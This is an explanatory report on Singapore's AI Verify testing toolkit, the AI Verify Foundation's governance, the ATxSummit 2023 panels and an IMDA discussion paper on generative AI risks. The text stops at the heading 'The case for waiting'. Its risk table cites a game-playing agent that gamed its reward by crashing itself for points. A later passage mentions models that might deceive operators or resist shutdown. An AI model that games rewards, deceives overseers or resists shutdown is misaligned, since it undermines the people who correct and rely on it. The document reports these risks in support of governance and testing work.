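# ATxSummit 2023 in Singapore and the launch of the AI Verify Foundation

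## What was ATxSummit 2023, and what is the AI Verify Foundation?

On 7 June 2023, at a technology conference in Singapore, the country's government released the source code of AI Verify, its voluntary scheme for testing artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The same day, it launched the AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit body that was to develop the scheme with help from outside government. AI Verify consists of a written testing framework, built on eleven principles such as fairness and transparency, and a software toolkit that companies run on their own AI models. Josephine Teo, then Minister for Communications and Information, announced the release and the launch in a speech that her ministry published as *Transcript of Speech by Minister for Communications and Information Mrs Josephine Teo* (2023). She named six companies as members: Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and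 Aicadium, an AI firm that the Singaporean state investor Temasek backs.

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is the agency behind AI Verify. IMDA says in *Singapore calls for a more interconnected, trusted and inclusive digital economy* (2023) that it develops the country's digital and media industries and regulates telecommunications and media. It also oversees data protection through the Personal Data Protection Commission. IMDA therefore both promotes the technology industry and regulates parts of it, which matters when considering who holds the Foundation accountable.

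### The summit and the events around it

The four-day Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) event had two main parts. ATxSummit was an invitation-only meeting, and ATxEnterprise was a trade show at a different venue. ATxAI, where Teo spoke, was a conference on AI governance within ATxSummit.

| Event | Dates (June 2023) | Place | Organiser | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATxSG | 6 to 9 | Both venues below | IMDA and the events company Informa Tech | Everyone below |
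| ATxSummit | 6 and 7 | Capella hotel, Sentosa island | IMDA | Invited leaders from government, business and technology |
| ATxAI | 7 | Capella hotel | IMDA, within ATxSummit | Several hundred technology professionals |
| ATxEnterprise | 7 to 9 | Singapore Expo | Informa Tech | Businesses in technology, media, telecommunications and satellites, and start-ups |

Lawrence Wong, then Deputy Prime Minister and Minister for Finance, opened ATxSummit on 6 June. Kaja Kallas, then Prime Minister of Estonia, also spoke. Jacinda Ardern, the former Prime Minister of New Zealand, sent a recorded address about how governments and companies should work together on generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content). Panels on both days also discussed this subject. Officials held closed roundtables with other governments and with companies.

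The figure for the ATxAI audience comes from *Google, Microsoft and other tech giants form alliance with IMDA*, by Straits Times reporter Chia (2023).

### From a voluntary framework to a testing tool

By then, Singapore had been issuing AI guidance for more than four years. It published the first edition of its Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 and a revised one in January 2020, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Singapore Expands Its AI Governance Approach to Include Generative AI* (2024). The framework was voluntary advice for organisations in any sector that use AI. The second edition, as IMDA describes it, added considerations such as robustness and reproducibility, and widened a section on dealing with customers to cover other stakeholders. Both editions concerned what Morgan Lewis calls traditional AI, meaning models such as decision trees that make predictions from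 historical data. Teo told the ATxAI audience that the framework was the first of its kind in Asia.

A company may follow advice of this sort exactly and still have no agreed way to show a customer or a regulator that it has done so. IMDA built AI Verify to fill that gap with standardised tests and a final report. Its launch release, available as Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future*, lists the organisations that IMDA consulted on the first version, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Meta, Microsoft, Singapore Airlines and the banks DBS and Standard Chartered.

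In May 2022 IMDA released the scheme for an international pilot as a "minimum viable product", a first version with just enough features to be usable. IMDA said more than 50 local and multinational companies, including Dell, Hitachi, IBM and the bank UBS, had shown "interest", which does not necessarily mean that they all used it or completed tests.

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about halfway between the start of the pilot and the summit. IMDA had designed AI Verify for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples to predict a category or a number, and it had no tests for systems that generate text. At the launch, IMDA said that the existing principles still applied to generative AI and that the Foundation would gather the expertise to extend the toolkit to it.

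### A subsidiary with members

The name and the member list suggest an industry consortium. In law the Foundation is something else. Morgan Lewis describes it as a wholly owned, not-for-profit subsidiary of IMDA, and the official page, AI Verify Foundation's *About the Foundation*, confirms this in nearly the same words. The companies that join are members by contract only. A footnote to the membership charter of the AI Verify Foundation makes the point expressly: they are not members under the Foundation's constitution, and they have none of the rights that Singapore's Companies Act gives to the members of a company limited by guarantee. (That is a common form for non-profit bodies. It has members who guarantee its debts up to a set sum, where an ordinary company has shareholders.)

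The Foundation has three stated tasks. The first is to build a community that uses and develops testing frameworks, code, standards and best practices. The second is to offer a neutral platform where organisations can share ideas on testing and governing AI. The third is to promote AI testing through education and outreach, and the charter also lists marketing.

The Foundation has two classes of members. The seven premier members at launch, IMDA and the six companies Teo named, were responsible for setting the Foundation's strategic direction and AI Verify's development roadmap. General members, such as Adobe, DBS, Meta, the Chinese AI company SenseTime and Singapore Airlines, have no such power.

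Versions of the release differ on how many general members the AI Verify Foundation had on its first day. The copy on Microsoft's site gives more than 50, while PR Newswire's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future* (2023), dated the day of the launch, gives more than 60. The higher number fits better with other accounts. Chia reported at least 60 industry players the next day, and at the foundation's first-anniversary event, IMDA's chief executive, Lew Chuen Hong, said that membership had doubled from 60 at launch to more than 120.

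That count, from mid-2024, is the latest from an official. Sagar Shankaran, founder of the AI vendor CallSphere, puts the 2026 membership at nine premier and more than 180 general members. A vendor's blog is weak support for the second number, but AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms the first, listing nine premier members: AWS, Dell, Google, IBM, IMDA, Microsoft, Red Hat, Resaro and Salesforce. TechNode Global reported that AWS and Dell joined in 2024. Resaro tests AI systems for clients. Aicadium is no longer a premier member and now appears among the general members in AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say*.

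Under the charter, each premier member appoints one representative to a Governing Committee, and these representatives elect a chair. The chair may invite other people, who can speak but not vote. The committee aims for consensus. If it has to vote, each representative has one vote, two-thirds of the representatives must be present, and a simple majority decides. With nine premier members, the quorum is six, so four votes can carry a decision if only six attend. The chair breaks ties. Changing the charter requires the votes of two-thirds of all representatives, which today is six of nine.

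On paper, the companies can outvote IMDA eight to one, but the charter gives the committee limited powers. It provides "guidance" on strategy and membership, and sets the direction only of the product roadmap. As the owner, IMDA presumably keeps the powers that company law gives an owner, whatever the committee decides. IMDA has also held the chair. In October 2024 the head of the governing body was Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive of IMDA, according to the AI Verify Foundation's account of a members' meeting. Shameek Kundu was introduced at the same meeting as the new executive director. His profile on the website of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, *Shameek Kundu*, lists a spell at TruEra, a Silicon Valley start-up that made software for testing AI, and an earlier post as chief data officer at Standard Chartered.

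### Why IMDA wanted outside contributors

IMDA launched the Foundation mainly because methods for testing AI were still undeveloped. In its launch release, it called AI testing technology "nascent" and cited a need to "crowd in" expertise from companies and researchers. The Foundation still gives this reason on its FAQ page, adding that there are significant gaps in testing and that it cannot develop the field alone. Teo expected system developers, solution providers and researchers to use AI Verify and contribute to it, and expected this to produce better testing tools.

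Contributors can write a new test as a plugin, a separate component that slots into the toolkit, and others can build sets of tests for a particular industry on top of the toolkit. A bank that knows what unfair lending looks like could in principle supply a test that IMDA's engineers would not have thought of.

The licence gives companies a reason to take part. Contributors submit code under the Apache License 2.0, and the Foundation releases it under the same terms, which let anyone use, alter and sell software built on it. Under the charter, members own whatever they create using the open code. A firm can therefore build a paid service around the public toolkit and keep the rights to its own additions. The software company Amdocs, a general member, has announced that it will embed the AI Verify toolkit in its services, for example.

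The launch also had an international motive. IMDA presented AI Verify as consistent with the AI principles of the European Union and the OECD, and the release's headline was about shaping international standards. Singapore is a small market, so a test report that only Singaporean firms recognise would be of little use to a multinational company. Having Google, IBM and Microsoft in the project made wider recognition more likely.

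### Companies that sell AI, steering a tool that tests it

The arrangement creates a conflict of interest. Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce sell AI products, so they have reason to prefer tests that are cheap to run and that their own products do well on. If they set the roadmap, they can give low priority to tests that are inconvenient for them. Google and Microsoft had already advised IMDA on the first version.

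Some members also have an opposing interest, because they sell testing or governance services and gain when customers believe they must buy testing. The companies were quite open about this in their launch endorsements, which IMDA collected in *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*. IBM's representative wrote that the company supported the AI Verify framework in its own AI governance platform, and Aicadium's wrote that it was committed to algorithmic audits and third-party test labs. Resaro, which sells its services as an independent tester, has since contributed new testing algorithms to version 2.0 of the toolkit. BGA, a general member that works between regulators and businesses, welcomed the Foundation in its statement for the AI Verify Foundation as a place where companies can influence how AI is built, tested and regulated.

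These motives don't prove that anyone has skewed a test. The best protection against that is the open code, because anyone can read how the toolkit calculates a fairness score. A rival or an academic who finds the calculation slanted can publish the fault or release a corrected copy. Kathy Baxter, who works on AI ethics at Salesforce, argued in the launch endorsements that open source would create a level playing field. At the conference, she said that opening the discussion to more parties kept the decisions from falling to "the same handful of individuals".

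Her argument holds for existing tests but is weaker for tests that nobody writes. The Governing Committee decides which risks to prioritize next, and under the charter its proceedings are confidential unless it chooses otherwise. General members might object, but they have no vote. The charter also does not require representatives to recuse themselves from decisions that affect their own company's business, though the separate membership agreements could.

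IMDA's presence is the other safeguard, and probably the stronger one, because the agency both owns the Foundation and votes in it. A government body has less to gain from a lenient test than a vendor does, but IMDA also has the job of making Singapore attractive to the same companies. Excluding those companies would have deprived the Foundation of expertise, since they employ many of the people who know how these systems fail.

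The conflict matters more when a test result has greater consequences. In June 2023 the consequences were small because AI Verify was voluntary, set no ethical standards and did not guarantee that a system was safe. A company could gain little more than some good publicity from a lenient test. The AI Verify Foundation now also accredits commercial testing firms, so its decisions have greater consequences, and one such firm, Resaro, has a vote on its Governing Committee.

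## What could the open-sourced AI Verify toolkit test?

The toolkit that IMDA released in June 2023 could test models that sort cases into categories or predict a number. It measured a model's fairness, explainability and robustness. For the rest of the framework, such as security and human oversight, it recorded the company's answers about its own practices.

The AI Verify Foundation's 71-page *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023), dated the day before the launch, shows the kind of report the toolkit produced. In it, an imaginary firm, ABC Company, tests a mock model that predicts whether a loan applicant will default.

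### One assessment from start to finish

According to AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works*, a company first picks a ready-made report template or lays out its own report, and this choice determines which tests and checklists it must complete. It then loads its trained model as a file, along with test data for which it already knows the right answers. ABC's model is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

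The tests run on the company's own computers, so the company doesn't have to send its model or data elsewhere. The toolkit treats the model as a black box, feeding in cases and recording the predictions without examining how the model works inside.

Next, the company names the sensitive features it wants to check, such as gender or race, and chooses its fairness metrics using a decision tree in the software. ABC chose gender and two metrics. The toolkit then runs the technical tests.

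The process checks are a list of practices, each of which the company marks "yes", "no" or "not applicable", with space to elaborate. AI Verify Foundation's *8. Complete Process Checklist* reserves "yes" for practices that the company has implemented and can document. The toolkit then combines the charts and answers into a report and adds standard advice. All three of ABC's technical tests ran. Of its 85 process checks, the company marked 32 "yes", 29 "no" and 24 "not applicable".

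### Eleven principles and 85 checks

| Group | Principle | Process checks, June 2023 | Technical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency on the use of AI | Transparency | 8 | No |
| Understanding how models reach decisions | Explainability | 1 | Yes |
| | Repeatability and reproducibility | 15 | No |
| Safety and resilience | Safety | 9 | No |
| | Security | 14 | No |
| | Robustness | 7 | Yes |
| Fairness | Fairness | 10 | Yes |
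| | Data governance | 4 | No |
| Management and oversight | Accountability | 8 | No |
| | Human agency and oversight | 8 | No |
| | Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 1 | No |

A principle such as explainability is too vague to test directly, so the framework breaks it down in stages. *AI Verify*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, traces explainability through these stages. The framework first defines it as the ability to assess the factors behind a system's decision, its overall behaviour and its implications, then derives two criteria from that definition.

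- The developer runs methods that show users what drives the model. The process is a technical test of how much each feature (each input, such as income) contributes to the output, and the metric is the set of contributions that the test calculates.
- The developer shows a preference for models that people can interpret. The process is to write down why it chose a less explainable model, with the risks and trade-offs, and the metric is the document itself.

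The framework also allows for thresholds, which are values that a regulator or industry body would accept. IMDA set none in the pilot because AI and the methods for testing it were changing quickly, but it planned to add thresholds for particular uses later.

Accounts differ on how many principles the process checks covered because they describe different versions. The June 2023 fact sheet on Microsoft's site gives all eleven, while Future of Privacy Forum marks security, data governance and inclusive growth as "Presently NA". OECD's *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, a post about the 2022 pilot, lists only eight principles, all with process checks. The sample report has 19 checks for the other three, so IMDA must have added them between the pilot and the open-source release. *An Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes in Singapore and Worldwide (Part 1)*, by Lai, Lim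 and colleagues (2024), still described the pilot's eight principles.

### Fairness: measuring a gap

The fairness test compares a model's errors across groups. In an invented example, groups A and B each contain 100 applicants who would repay a loan, and the model refuses 10 of them in A and 20 in B. If "creditworthy" counts as the positive outcome, each of these refusals is a false negative, so the false-negative rate is 10% in A and 20% in B.

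The toolkit would report the gap of 10 percentage points, but not whether the gap is acceptable, because the framework sets no limit. The company would decide that, or a regulator if one gets involved.

A different metric can hide this gap. Suppose the model also approves some applicants who will default, 9 in A and 8 in B, which brings total approvals to 99 in A and 88 in B. The false discovery rate, which is the share of approved applicants who default, is then one in eleven for both groups, even though the model still refuses creditworthy people in B twice as often. A lender may care more about this rate than about the false-negative rate, which matters more to refused applicants.

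ABC chose the false discovery rate as one of the two metrics for its summary. The full table of ten metrics appears only in an annex, on page 67.

That annex's glossary defines the false-negative rate as the share of wrong predictions among actual negatives, when the usual definition concerns actual positives. Some figures also contradict the glossary. Among the cases that a model predicts as positive, the shares of right and wrong predictions must add up to 100%, so the gap between men and women must be the same size in both. For the same outcome, the annex gives gaps of 0.04 for wrong predictions and 0.026 for right ones. The data are mock, but the annex was the Foundation's own example of a finished report.

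### Explainability: dividing the credit among features

For explainability, the toolkit uses SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), an existing open-source method. AI Verify's *SHAP Toolbox* describes it as an application of Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. SHAP treats the model's features as the players. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature becomes known, across every order in which the features could be revealed.

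Two features are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a model uses income and debt to estimate the chance that an applicant will repay, again with invented numbers. Its output is 0.30 given neither feature, 0.50 given only income, 0.35 given only debt, and 0.60 given both.

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Debt first, then income | 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25 | 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05 |
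| Average (Shapley value) | 0.225 | 0.075 |

The two values add up to 0.30, the full rise from 0.30 to 0.60. Income therefore accounts for three-quarters of the rise for this applicant. Each additional feature doubles the number of combinations, so the work grows quickly. ABC's eight features make 256 combinations. A trained model usually can't accept a blank, so the software fills in an "unknown" feature with values from other records.

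The sample report contains one chart for the whole model, made by averaging the size of each feature's contribution over all predictions. Loan amount ranks first, followed by income, age, gender and race. The chart shows that the mock model relies on gender and race more than on home ownership. It doesn't show whether being a woman raises or lowers an applicant's predicted risk, because the averaging drops the plus and minus signs.

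Two outside reviewers, Kaye and Dixon (2023), have questioned the use of SHAP in government tools. *Risky Analysis*, their survey for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, found that more than 38% of the AI governance tools they reviewed used or mentioned at least one of three measures that researchers consider problematic. The survey included IMDA's software, but the 38% figure is for the whole sample, not AI Verify in particular. IAPP's *The well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* reports their objection that people typically use SHAP and a similar method, LIME, to explain a single decision. This objection applies to a chart like ABC's, which turns explanations of individual decisions into a ranking for the entire model.

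### Robustness: changing the inputs

A robustness test alters the inputs and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. If a slightly blurred photograph or a small change in recorded income leads to a different answer, the model may fail in ordinary use, and someone could exploit the weakness.

In the sample report, the toolkit uses a boundary attack, which adds a large amount of random noise to a case until the model gets it wrong, then removes as much noise as it can without the model getting it right again. The method needs only the model's answers, so it works without access to the model's internals. On 2,500 test cases, ABC's accuracy fell from 50% to 26%, and the report recommends ways to make the model more robust.

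Developers designed this attack for images, and the AI Verify Foundation warns in the annex that using it on tables of data is "not well-tested". In the one altered case shown, an 86-year-old applicant becomes 0 years old, the gender code changes from 1 to about 233,601, and the race code changes from 2 to about 37,768. No lender will receive such an application, so the fall in accuracy is weak evidence of how the model would handle real ones.

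The starting accuracy of 50% is arguably more worrying than the drop, because a coin toss would do as well on a yes-or-no question. The report's advice deals only with the drop, and the annex states that performance on the two datasets is the same, although the figures directly above that statement are 50% and 26%.

### Three trials presented at the launch

AI Verify Foundation's *Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence (ATxAI) 2023* summarises how three companies described their pilots at the event. IBM had tested a credit-risk model, and its speaker, Anup Kumar, said the toolkit produced a report in 15 minutes. He compared the experience to "eating your recipe", because AI Verify uses several of IBM's open-source tools. Helen Wang of UBS described a test on an internal model that predicts income. UBS found the process checklist comprehensive and the software easy for non-technical staff to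 use.

Singapore Airlines tried AI Verify on Joey, a chatbot that answers employees' questions about human resources. Joey used a language model to find and rank relevant documents, and the technical tests did not support that kind of model. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *From beta testing to success*, the airline used the written framework and the process checks instead. It spent substantial time learning how the principles worked, setting up a test environment and documenting its findings. It then added checks on the principles to different stages of its development process and improved its model card, which describes a model's purpose and limits.

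IBM's 15-minute figure therefore probably covers only the software's part of the job. Gathering evidence for 85 checks takes people much longer, unless they have already collected it.

Users gave these three accounts at a product launch, and one of those users, IBM, was also a founding premier member of the Foundation. None of the accounts describes a controlled evaluation, such as planting a known bias in a model to see whether the toolkit finds it, or comparing the results with those of another tool. They do show that outside companies could run the software or follow the checklist, and the airline's account is useful because it reports that part of the trial didn't work. In AI Verify Foundation's *IBM's Journey Towards Responsible AI Adoption with AI Verify*, IBM itself called the science of such testing nascent and wanted international help to improve all three kinds of technical test.

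### The limits of testing yourself

IMDA and the Foundation acknowledged the toolkit's main limits. *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit*, the Foundation's leaflet for prospective users, says the toolkit works only with supervised learning and does not cover generative AI or large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It also says there is "no pass or fail". The fact sheet on Microsoft's site adds that the tests work with most tabular and image datasets but do not guarantee that a system is safe or unbiased.

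Companies did not always distinguish between testing and passing. Two months before the launch, the credit-software vendor finbots.ai announced in *finbots.ai completes AI Verify* (2023) that it was among the first to "successfully complete" the scheme. Completing it means only that the tests ran and someone filled in the checklist. ABC's mock model also completed it, although the model was about as accurate as a coin toss and had 29 checks marked "no".

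A self-assessment is still useful to customers. The calculations are public, so a customer's engineer who receives the same model and data can repeat them. The checklist also makes a company put its gaps in writing. ABC's report, for instance, records that the firm has no process for testing for bias throughout the system's life. A customer can then ask why, which is harder when a vendor offers only a general promise of responsible AI.

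But the company controls nearly everything that goes into the report. It supplies the test data, which may be cleaner or less varied than the data the model handles in use. It could test one version of a model and sell another. It also decides which groups to compare. ABC's data included age and race, but the firm ran the fairness test only on gender. The process checks are weaker still, because the toolkit records a "yes" without verifying that the document behind it exists or that staff follow it.

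The leaflet allows for independent assessment as well as self-assessment. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) argues that third-party assurance reduces conflicts of interest and is more likely to be impartial than an internal assessment. An outside tester can choose the data and ask to see the documents, but it may still depend on the client for its fee and would have no agreed threshold for fairness.

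Kaye and Dixon warn that ineffective governance tools can create false confidence. With AI Verify, the danger probably lies more in how people read the result than in the calculations, because a long report with the name of a government agency's scheme on the cover looks a lot like a certificate.

### Version 2

Version 2 made the toolkit more useful to banks and easier to install. In April 2025, according to AI Verify Foundation, the toolkit incorporated Veritas, a testing toolkit for the finance industry associated with the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator. The foundation's *Introduction* describes the additions, which include tests of how the balance between performance and fairness shifts as a company changes its cut-off. A bank could see, for example, how many more defaults to expect if it lowered the score needed for a loan and so refused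 fewer creditworthy people in group B, but it would still have to choose the cut-off itself.

Version 2 also improved image testing by accepting custom models built with PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, and adding a set of tools for corrupting images. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* lists two explainability methods in addition to SHAP, both of which plot how predictions change as one feature rises or falls. These plots show the direction of a feature's effect, which ABC's bar chart does not.

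Developers can now install each test separately and run it from the command line. At the launch of the Veritas integration, Timothy Lin of Resaro showed that a setup that used to take 15 minutes now takes two lines of code and less than two minutes, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Veritas, AI Verify, and Beyond*.

The toolkit's scope has hardly changed. Version 2 still tests only models that work on tables or images, and its documentation still refers to 85 process checks. The Foundation handles generative AI with a separate tool and a revised version of the written framework from May 2025.

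There is little public evidence of how AI Verify is used. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify users* presents accounts from Dell, IBM, Singapore Airlines, STRIDES Digital and X0PA, among others. STRIDES Digital predicts when electric vehicle charging points will be occupied. X0PA sells hiring software and had already advised IMDA on the first version of AI Verify. The Foundation selected these accounts, and most of the companies have some tie to it or to the scheme's development. The accounts show that several firms have tried AI Verify on real products, but not how many use it regularly or whether any customer has turned down a model because of a report.

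## What did the panels and the discussion paper say about governing generative AI?

The AI Verify toolkit could not test generative AI, but much of the summit was about how to govern it. Speakers broadly agreed that the field needed better tests, clearer duties for the companies involved and more openness about training data. Some also wanted regulation or legal liability, but Singapore's government preferred to develop testing tools first and decide about legislation later.

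IMDA and the Foundation wrote most of the surviving accounts of the panels, and they emphasized where the panelists agreed. Reporters and a lawyer in the audience recorded some of the sharper remarks.

### "Pause or Play"

Lawrence Wong's opening speech on 6 June dealt mainly with the digital economy, but he also asked what would stop increasingly human-like AI systems from spreading falsehoods, running scams that are hard to detect or carrying out foreign influence operations. In *DPM Lawrence Wong at the Asia Tech x Singapore 2023 (ATxSG)*, Wong (2023) promised to expand the AI testing community, run pilot projects with industry and push for testing standards, but offered no new law.

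Wong mentioned calls for a pause in AI research but neither backed nor rejected them. His own plea to slow down "from time to time" was about digital services in general, and his examples included elderly people who still write cheques. Damazo-Santos (2023), in *Singapore to dive deeper into AI development*, quoted a remark missing from the official transcript: "if things are broken, many people get upset".

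Two panels that day shared the title "Pause or Play". The title probably alludes to an open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, asked developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The advance programme, Asia Tech x Singapore's *ATxSG 2023 Appendix* (2023), described the panels in terms of business opportunities, new uses and effects on jobs, and mentioned a pause only in the title.

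Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digitalisation minister, joined Ahmed Mazhari of Microsoft and Keith Strier of the chipmaker Nvidia on the first panel. According to IMDA, they noted that AI might pose an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, and agreed on the need for better public education and international regulation. IMDA's summary does not include their reasoning or attribute the points to individual speakers.

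Teng (2023), in *Navigating the perilous road of Generative AI*, reported further comments by the company speakers Strier and Mazhari. Strier pointed out that the world's top 500 supercomputers are in only 34 countries, and argued that generative AI gives people in other countries access to a technology their own countries could not build. Mazhari was pleased that people were "already accepting regulations as the way forward" for a technology he said was about six months old.

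The second panel brought together seven companies that build or sell AI, including Anthropic, Cohere, Stability AI and Aicadium. They discussed new workplace uses and stressed the importance of third-party tools for assessing AI's performance, safety and capability. They added that a system should suit its setting, since its predictions could affect decisions in fields such as law enforcement and healthcare.

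Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. At a separate research symposium on AI governance that week, on 5 June, he said he hoped the pause would lead to a general safety framework, according to AI Singapore's *AISG AI Governance Research Symposium 2023* (2023).

### Testing without an answer key

At the first ATxAI panel on 7 June, Michael Sellitto, then interim head of policy at Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, stressed the lack of good ways to evaluate models. He called on industry, government, academia and civil society to develop rigorous tests that others could repeat. According to the AI Verify Foundation, Kathy Baxter of Salesforce and Yan Shuicheng, visiting chief scientist at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), said one obstacle is that judging generated content is partly subjective.

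IMDA and Aicadium described this problem in the discussion paper they released that day, available as AI Verify Foundation's *Generative AI*. The usual measures for supervised learning need a known right answer, such as whether a borrower defaulted. They don't work for a chatbot's summary of a long contract, because many summaries would be acceptable and two lawyers might rank them differently.

Michael Zeller, head of AI strategy at Temasek, wanted independent third parties to evaluate models on agreed metrics. His proposal depends on solving the problem that Baxter and Yan raised, because independent testing is of limited use if two testers would score the same answer differently. Zeller also called the Foundation a critical first step, but he was not a neutral observer, because Temasek backs Aicadium.

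Baxter argued that companies should share their work on ethics and security instead of treating it as a competitive advantage. She pointed to the Foundation and to the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Chia reported that on the next panel, Elham Tabassi of NIST said there was an immediate need for guidance on verifying models and for documentation of the checks already done.

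### Who is responsible for a wrong answer?

The second ATxAI panel debated whether current approaches to AI governance were effective. Asia Tech x Singapore's *ATxAI 2023* (2023) lists the panellists as Tabassi, Zeng, Ansgar Koene of the consulting firm EY, and Kay Firth-Butterfield of the Centre for Trustworthy Technology, a World Economic Forum centre. They discussed how to divide duties between the developer of a generative model and its deployer, the organisation that uses it in a product or service.

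In a then-recent New York court case, a lawyer had used ChatGPT for legal research and cited cases that did not exist. Checking them was the lawyer's job, but Firth-Butterfield asked what incentive a developer has to improve its model's answers if it faces no liability for those that are "plainly wrong". Her harder example, which Teng also reported, was a doctor in a busy emergency room who asks a language model trained by other people for a diagnosis and gets an incorrect one.

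Koene explained that a model that "hallucinates" is working as its developers intended. They train it to produce text that a person is likely to accept as a good answer, he said, and none of the training aims to make the output true. This arguably strengthens the case for developer liability, because developers can't easily excuse a predictable result of their design as an accident.

But Koene also saw why regulators would struggle to write the rules. He compared generative AI to a vehicle that could be used as a bicycle, a car or a truck. Each has its own traffic rules, and the regulator doesn't know which of the three the user has in mind.

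The panel also debated training data that people had put online without expecting anyone to build AI with it. Speakers asked whether this use exploited creative workers or violated privacy, and Firth-Butterfield cited US case law that favoured creators who could prove a commercial loss. But she also said that ChatGPT's answers come from data created mainly in the global North and mainly by men, and that if indigenous communities refuse to let developers use their data, as some have, the models will lack their voices too.

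All the panellists wanted developers to disclose more about training data, how a model operates, and what people should and should not use it for. Jeremy Lua, a lawyer who attended the summit, wrote in Norton Rose Fulbright's *Takeaways from Singapore's ATxSummit 2023* (2023) that he left thinking regulation was critical but needed support from professional standards and education. He also thought users and developers should both be liable, depending on the context.

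### Six risks

IMDA and Aicadium wrote their discussion paper for senior leaders in government and business. They described six risks of generative AI.

| Risk | An example from the paper |
|---|---|
| Mistakes and "hallucinations" | Convincing but wrong answers to medical questions |
| Privacy and confidentiality | Samsung employees reportedly pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT |
| Disinformation, toxic content and cyber-threats | Security researchers used AI to produce a complete attack, from phishing email to malicious code, without writing any code themselves |
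| Copyright | Getty Images sued over the use of its photographs in an image generator |
| Embedded bias | Image generators showed an "African worker" in ragged clothes and a "European worker" as happy and affluent |
| Values and alignment | A game-playing agent crashed itself repeatedly to gain points |

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. The game-playing agent did what its designers had rewarded rather than what they had intended. Chatbot developers face a related trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness. Too much weight on harmlessness makes a chatbot give safe but useless answers, while too much on helpfulness may lead it to produce toxic ones.

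Some of these risks can spread to many products through foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that others can adapt to particular tasks. Each product that a company builds on a foundation model may inherit its biases or weaknesses, so a single flaw can affect the customers of many firms.

### Cloud contracts and food labels

IMDA and Aicadium grouped their proposals under six dimensions: accountability, data use, model development and deployment, assurance and evaluation, safety and alignment research, and the public good.

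For accountability, they wanted governments and developers to draw up a shared responsibility framework like those in cloud computing, where the provider and the customer each take on specified security measures. Typically, the provider protects the data centre and the customer decides who may log in. In AI, the developer might have to test the model for general faults, and a hospital that deploys it might have to check its answers to medical questions.

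IMDA and Aicadium acknowledged that responsibility is harder to divide for AI, because when an application fails, it can be difficult to tell whether the model or the software built on top of it caused the error. They also called liability a complex topic and left it unresolved, so their framework would set out what each party should do but not who compensates the patient in Firth-Butterfield's emergency room example.

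IMDA and Aicadium compared their proposed disclosure standards to the "nutrition labels" on food. A label would cover a model's capabilities, limitations and test results, its training datasets, the safeguards its developer has added, and its intended and restricted uses. Developers already published some of this information in model cards, though not always completely. They accepted that developers had legitimate reasons to protect commercial secrets, but did not specify what developers could withhold.

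The accountability proposals included marking AI-generated content, for example with a watermark. Simon Chesterman, a professor at the National University of Singapore, thought this would be extremely hard to achieve without binding rules. He said in Asia Tech x Singapore's *The emergence of CHATGPT and regulatory approaches to governance and disinformation* that even with such rules, people could copy models and run them beyond anyone's control.

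The main difficulty with data was legal uncertainty. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act lets organisations collect publicly available personal data without consent if the collection is reasonable, but nobody had yet established whether collecting data from across the internet to train a model counts as reasonable. IMDA and Aicadium asked governments to clarify such questions, and suggested that organisations work together on trusted data sources to reduce bias.

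*Generative AI: Implications for Trust and Governance* called standard evaluation metrics a "no-regrets move". Each developer used its own benchmarks, which made models hard to compare. Common metrics could cover safety, performance on tasks such as summarising, and environmental impact, such as the energy used in training.

Independent testers would give the results more credibility. IMDA and Aicadium also wanted to borrow methods from cybersecurity, such as red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and bounties for reporting flaws. They thought AI testing might eventually resemble the testing and monitoring of drugs. That would be a large step from AI Verify, because a drug regulator can keep a product off the market.

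The discussion paper proposed that governments invest in safety and alignment research, which lagged behind the development of generative AI itself. It called for research centres in Asia as well as in the US and Europe, partly to draw on more of the world's talent and partly to include other regions' safety priorities and ethical norms. For the public good, it recommended consumer education, job training, and shared infrastructure on which smaller companies and researchers could develop and test models.

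### Why existential risk got only a box

In a short box on existential risk, IMDA and Aicadium noted that prominent experts had asked for an oversight agency, regulatory controls on very large models and limits on access to computing power. They agreed that someone needed to monitor very powerful AI, but concentrated on generative AI of any size because its development and use already affected trust and safety.

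Choosing between present and future dangers matters less for research than for testing, because better methods of understanding and controlling models would help with both. The discussion paper's example safety metrics cover fairness, explainability, robustness, memorised data and toxic output. None would directly show whether a model could deceive its operators or resist shutdown, so a government that used only these tests would learn little about the dangers that worried the experts.

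### The case for waiting

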